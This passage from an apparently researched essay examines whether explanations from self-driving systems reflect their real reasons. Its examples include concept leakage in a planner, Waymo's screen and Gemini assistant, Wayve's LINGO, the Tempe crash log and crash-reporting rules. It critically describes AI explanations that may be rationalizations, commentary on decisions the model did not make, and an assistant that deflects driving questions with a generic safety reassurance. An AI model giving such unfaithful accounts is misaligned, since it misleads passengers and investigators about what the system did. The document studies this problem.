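This leakage occurs in trained networks. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment with concepts deliberately chosen to be useless for the task. A classifier given the computed concept values still reached high accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5 when it was given yes-or-no labels instead. Leakage can also occur when a model identifies concepts correctly. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model correctly identifies the concept "young" but also uses its value to store the name of a basketball team. The paper adds that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't make the model perform worse.

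CW-Net's concept values are a poor guide to whether the named things are present, yet they are enough to reproduce the original planner's choice among 146 paths about 95% of the time. This suggests leakage, since the values seem to carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

The other reason is that several of the names match tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues gave to whole scenes in their dataset, such as being at an intersection or approaching a stopped vehicle. Such a tag is the same for every path the car might take. If CW-Net's training labels work the same way, perfect labels would give all 146 candidates the same score, so the planner can rank them only by differences in the concept values that are absent from the labels. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a path that drives on does bring the car closer to a stopped vehicle than one that brakes. But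 a concept named after a vehicle could also carry information about comfort, the speed limit or the car's recent motion.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels no longer match the images. If the model still predicts well, it must be using information that the concept labels don't describe. The paper's two tests found no leakage in its new design, but strong leakage in an older one whose last stage uses continuous concept values. *CBM-Bench* (2026) scores leakage for each concept separately, which could show whether "approaching stopped vehicle" carries information beyond what its name describes. Replacing continuous values with yes or no would be a simpler remedy, although *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that this may not stop leakage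 entirely.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage should be eliminated. It argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and that a model restricted to an incomplete list may perform its task much worse. That is a good argument for letting a car's planner use more information than a short list of concepts can hold, but also an argument against calling the display a full account of the planner's reasons. Calling the display "causally faithful" is fair if it means that the displayed values determined the choice among the candidates, but goes too far if it means that the things named on the display determined it.

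### A fixed list or free text

A fixed list of concepts also can't describe anything left out of it. If it has no entry for police officers, and an officer's hand signal affects the planner's internal numbers, that influence either disappears in the concept layer or leaks into the value of some other concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of leakage. A driving VLA could write "stopping for the police officer" even if nobody had thought of police officers when building it, but nothing ensures that its path depends on that sentence.

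Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked for concepts inside the planner without choosing a list of concepts in advance. They used planners that also score candidate paths, and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the numbers from just before the scoring step as a larger or smaller set of units, only some of which can be active at once. The version they chose had 256 units, with at most 64 active. They then looked for each unit's meaning by finding the scenes that activated it most.

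The units affect the driving. Switching off three that seemed harmful raised the planner's overall score from 0.496 to 0.593, while the original planner without the autoencoder scored 0.524. The car stayed within the drivable area more often but made less progress. Naming the units was harder, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary generally unfeasible. One unit that responds to a car ahead also influences the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars ahead are common near lights. Labelling this unit "car ahead" on a display would be reasonably accurate but wouldn't show what the planner was using it for.

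A language model could turn CW-Net's values into ordinary sentences, which passengers would find easier to understand than a column of percentages. A sentence such as "slowing because of a stopped vehicle" could then be checked against the values in the planner. If the language model also received the camera images and wrote "slowing because of the white van at the kerb", it would be adding the detail about the van, because the concept layer has a value for a stopped vehicle but doesn't identify which vehicle.

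## What vehicles in service tell passengers and investigators

CW-Net's displays were for trained safety drivers on a private track. Paying passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis get short messages and a drawing of the street.

### Waymo's passenger screen

Waymo (2019) gives an example similar to our crossing. A car has been stopped for longer than usual, and the passenger looks up at the screen. The screen shows where the pedestrians are and displays the message "yielding to pedestrians", which Waymo presents as an explicit statement of what the car is doing and why.

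In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, then Waymo's head of user research and design, says the screen shows the messages in a "status layer", along with traffic signals, speed limits and the progress of the trip. The car adds a sound only when passengers need to know something, for example when it brakes suddenly for an object they can't see.

These look like fixed messages that a program selects to suit the situation, but neither account describes how it selects them. The program might read the planner's record that a pedestrian was limiting the car's speed. Or it might show "yielding to pedestrians" whenever the car is stopped and someone is standing nearby. In the second case the message would be a rationalization, even though no language model wrote it, and a passenger would see the same message if the car had actually stopped for the van.

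The drawing is also selective. Waymo's designers first drew nearby vehicles from the lidar's laser points. Lidar only reaches the sides that face the car, so the vehicles looked half finished. The team worried that this would make passengers doubt how well the car understood its surroundings, so it replaced the points with flat blue rectangles. Pedestrians and cyclists still appear as real laser points, with moving arms and legs, and a white or blue underline distinguishes the two. A passenger can check that the car has detected a person at the crossing and classified them correctly. The rectangles are less informative because they look complete even when the sensors picked up only part of a vehicle.

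A green line shows the car's trajectory. At the crossing, this is information about the plan itself, but it contains no reason.

Passengers can also choose among three levels of spoken announcements, from "Reduced" to "Descriptive (full narration)", according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. The screen shows the spoken trip updates as text. Waymo doesn't specify whether full narration includes reasons for braking.

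### An assistant without driving data

In July 2026 Waymo added a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini to its new Ojai vehicles. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), passengers can use the assistant, still in beta, to change the temperature, ask about a monument or get information about the journey. They can also ask it to have the car pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route. Waymo says the assistant's answers come from a model that runs separately from the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the two as entirely independent.

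In December 2025, Wong published more than 1,200 lines of an earlier version of the assistant's instructions in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The lines were found in the code of Waymo's app. This version did bar the assistant from commenting on driving decisions. If a passenger questioned what the car was doing or complained about a mistake, the assistant was never to explain, confirm, deny or speculate. It had to decline politely and switch to a general statement about safety.

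The instructions also addressed Hardin's worry about an assistant speaking as if it were the car. If a passenger asked how it saw the road, the assistant had to attribute the sensors to the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its driving system, and never to itself.

Waymo told TechCrunch at the time that such features might or might not reach passengers. Under the old instructions, the assistant directed anyone who wanted to pull over to a button on the screen, and the released version differs at least in that respect. It is not publicly known whether the assistant is still barred from explaining the driving.

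The functions that Wong lists cover temperature, fan, lights, music, the support line and the car's location. None of them returns the planned trajectory or the detected objects, so any answer to "why did we stop?" would have been a guess, and a language model could easily have generated one about a pedestrian. Refusing to answer therefore seems to me the right design, but the reassurance that follows is harder to defend.

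A nervous passenger was meant to hear that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and keeps a safe distance from everything it sees. The passenger would have heard this even if they were nervous because the car had passed too close to a cyclist.

### What became of LINGO

Wayve, whose researchers made LingoQA, introduced LINGO-1 in *Robot car talk* in September 2023. The model was trained on commentary that expert drivers gave while driving. These drivers were explaining their own actions, unlike the people who wrote the explanations in BDD-X. Engineers could ask LINGO-1 questions such as "Why did you slow down?"

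In the announcement, Wayve presents the answers as insight into its driving model, but it also calls LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that LINGO-1's output didn't steer the car. LINGO-1 was therefore explaining decisions it hadn't made. Wayve disclosed this, but a reader could easily miss it because the company also promises to explain what affected "its driving decisions".

LINGO-2 followed in April 2024. *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) describes a closed-loop model that uses vision, language and action to explain and determine the driving, and reports that it was the first model of this type tested on public roads. Because one model produces both the text and the path, the text could have influenced the path. But AutoVLA also produces both, and its path hardly changed when Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of its text.

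Neither version of LINGO has become a visible part of Wayve's passenger service. Wayve began supervised rides in London with Uber on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Uber designed the screen, which shows the car's planned path and is available in 64 languages. Wayve's website still lists LINGO, but under Wayve Labs, beside a video generator and a research dataset. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes LINGO as a way for engineers "(and eventually passengers)" to talk to the car.

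### Driving VLAs in customers' cars

In China, carmakers have already sold driving VLAs to the public. 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025) reports that Li Auto released its VLA Driver Model in August 2025 and later extended it to parking and charging. Fan Haoyu, the company's senior vice president for products, credits reinforcement learning with the model's progress. This tells us how the model learns, but not whether any text an owner reads on the screen is the same text the planner received.

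XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, announced in November 2025 that its second-generation VLA would go from images to actions without first translating the images into language. If such a car displays a sentence, that sentence can't have been a step in planning the car's path, even if the same network wrote it. Writing out the reasoning takes time, so other developers are making the text optional or keeping the reasoning as internal numbers that a person can't read.

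The text-editing experiments described earlier used research models and NVIDIA's Alpamayo, so they don't show how the text relates to the path in Li Auto's or XPeng's cars.

### A crash in Tempe

According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, after a collision the company's human support staff contact the passenger through the car's loudspeakers or by phone, and a roadside team sets out. Establishing the cause takes much longer and depends on what the car recorded.

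The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published an unusually detailed example in 2019. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. After watching the video, the city's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been hard to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. It was a plausible explanation, but the car's log told against it:

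| Time before impact | Classification | What the system computed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary and outside the car's path |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary and outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | Other | Partly in the car's lane, so steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the lane, with a collision imminent |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Start slowing and sound a warning |

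The system had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had added the second of inaction before the warning to stop false alarms from causing hard braking.

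Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Investigators also had Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the approach with that braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Even so, the NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The evidence of the driver's inattention came from a camera inside the car, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the planner would have left it out.

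Uber's system was modular, so its log contained labels such as "bicycle". The log of an end-to-end driving model might have no such labels, in which case investigators would need to run interventions on the recorded data with the same version of the software. If the model had written a reasoning trace, they could use it to decide what to change first.

### Cars that block the road

The reason for a stop can also be outside the car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stood at dark traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo later explained that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed.

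The company wrote this account from its own records. The explanation "Stopped because the traffic light is out" would have been true for a passenger in one of those cars, but it would have left out the queue for remote help. A model that writes explanations from the camera images could not include that queue, because the images don't show it.

### Duties to record, report and inform

The law on automated vehicles deals mainly with records and reports. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision, has the most specific recording requirements of the rules already in force. Each vehicle must store the date and time of certain events, including activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

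The regulation requires a reason for some entries, chosen from a fixed list. The reason for a takeover request, for instance, can be a system failure or a missing driver. If a car under this regulation braked for the pedestrian hard enough to count as an emergency manoeuvre, its memory would contain the start and end of the manoeuvre but no mention of him. Gentle braking would leave no entry.

The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems covers more than lane keeping. It combines data recording with a safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on vehicles in service. These give authorities evidence about the whole system and recorded data about particular events, which is different from telling a passenger why the car stopped.

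Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can require that company to collect and share data as a condition of authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

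In the United States, a 2021 federal order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. Under a June 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious ones. The report form has space for a written narrative, which is the closest thing in these rules to an explanation in words, but the company writes it after the crash.

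Such a narrative can mislead as badly as generated text. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, although the car's cameras had recorded it, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

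| Rule | Recording | Reporting to authorities | Informing users | Explaining a single decision in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Listed events, with times and some coded reasons | Stored data must be retrievable | System status and takeover requests | Not required |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Possible condition of authorisation | Regulators can demand information | Takeover requests, where a person may have to drive | Not required |
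| US crash reporting order | No particular recorder required | Crash reports with a narrative | Not covered | Only in the company's narrative of a reported crash |

These three rules therefore give a passenger at the crossing no right to learn why the car braked. If the company chooses to display a reason, the rules include no test of whether it matches the planner's reason. The British Act makes it an offence to give regulators false safety information, or to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, but a false "yielding to pedestrians" message on a passenger's screen would probably be neither offence.
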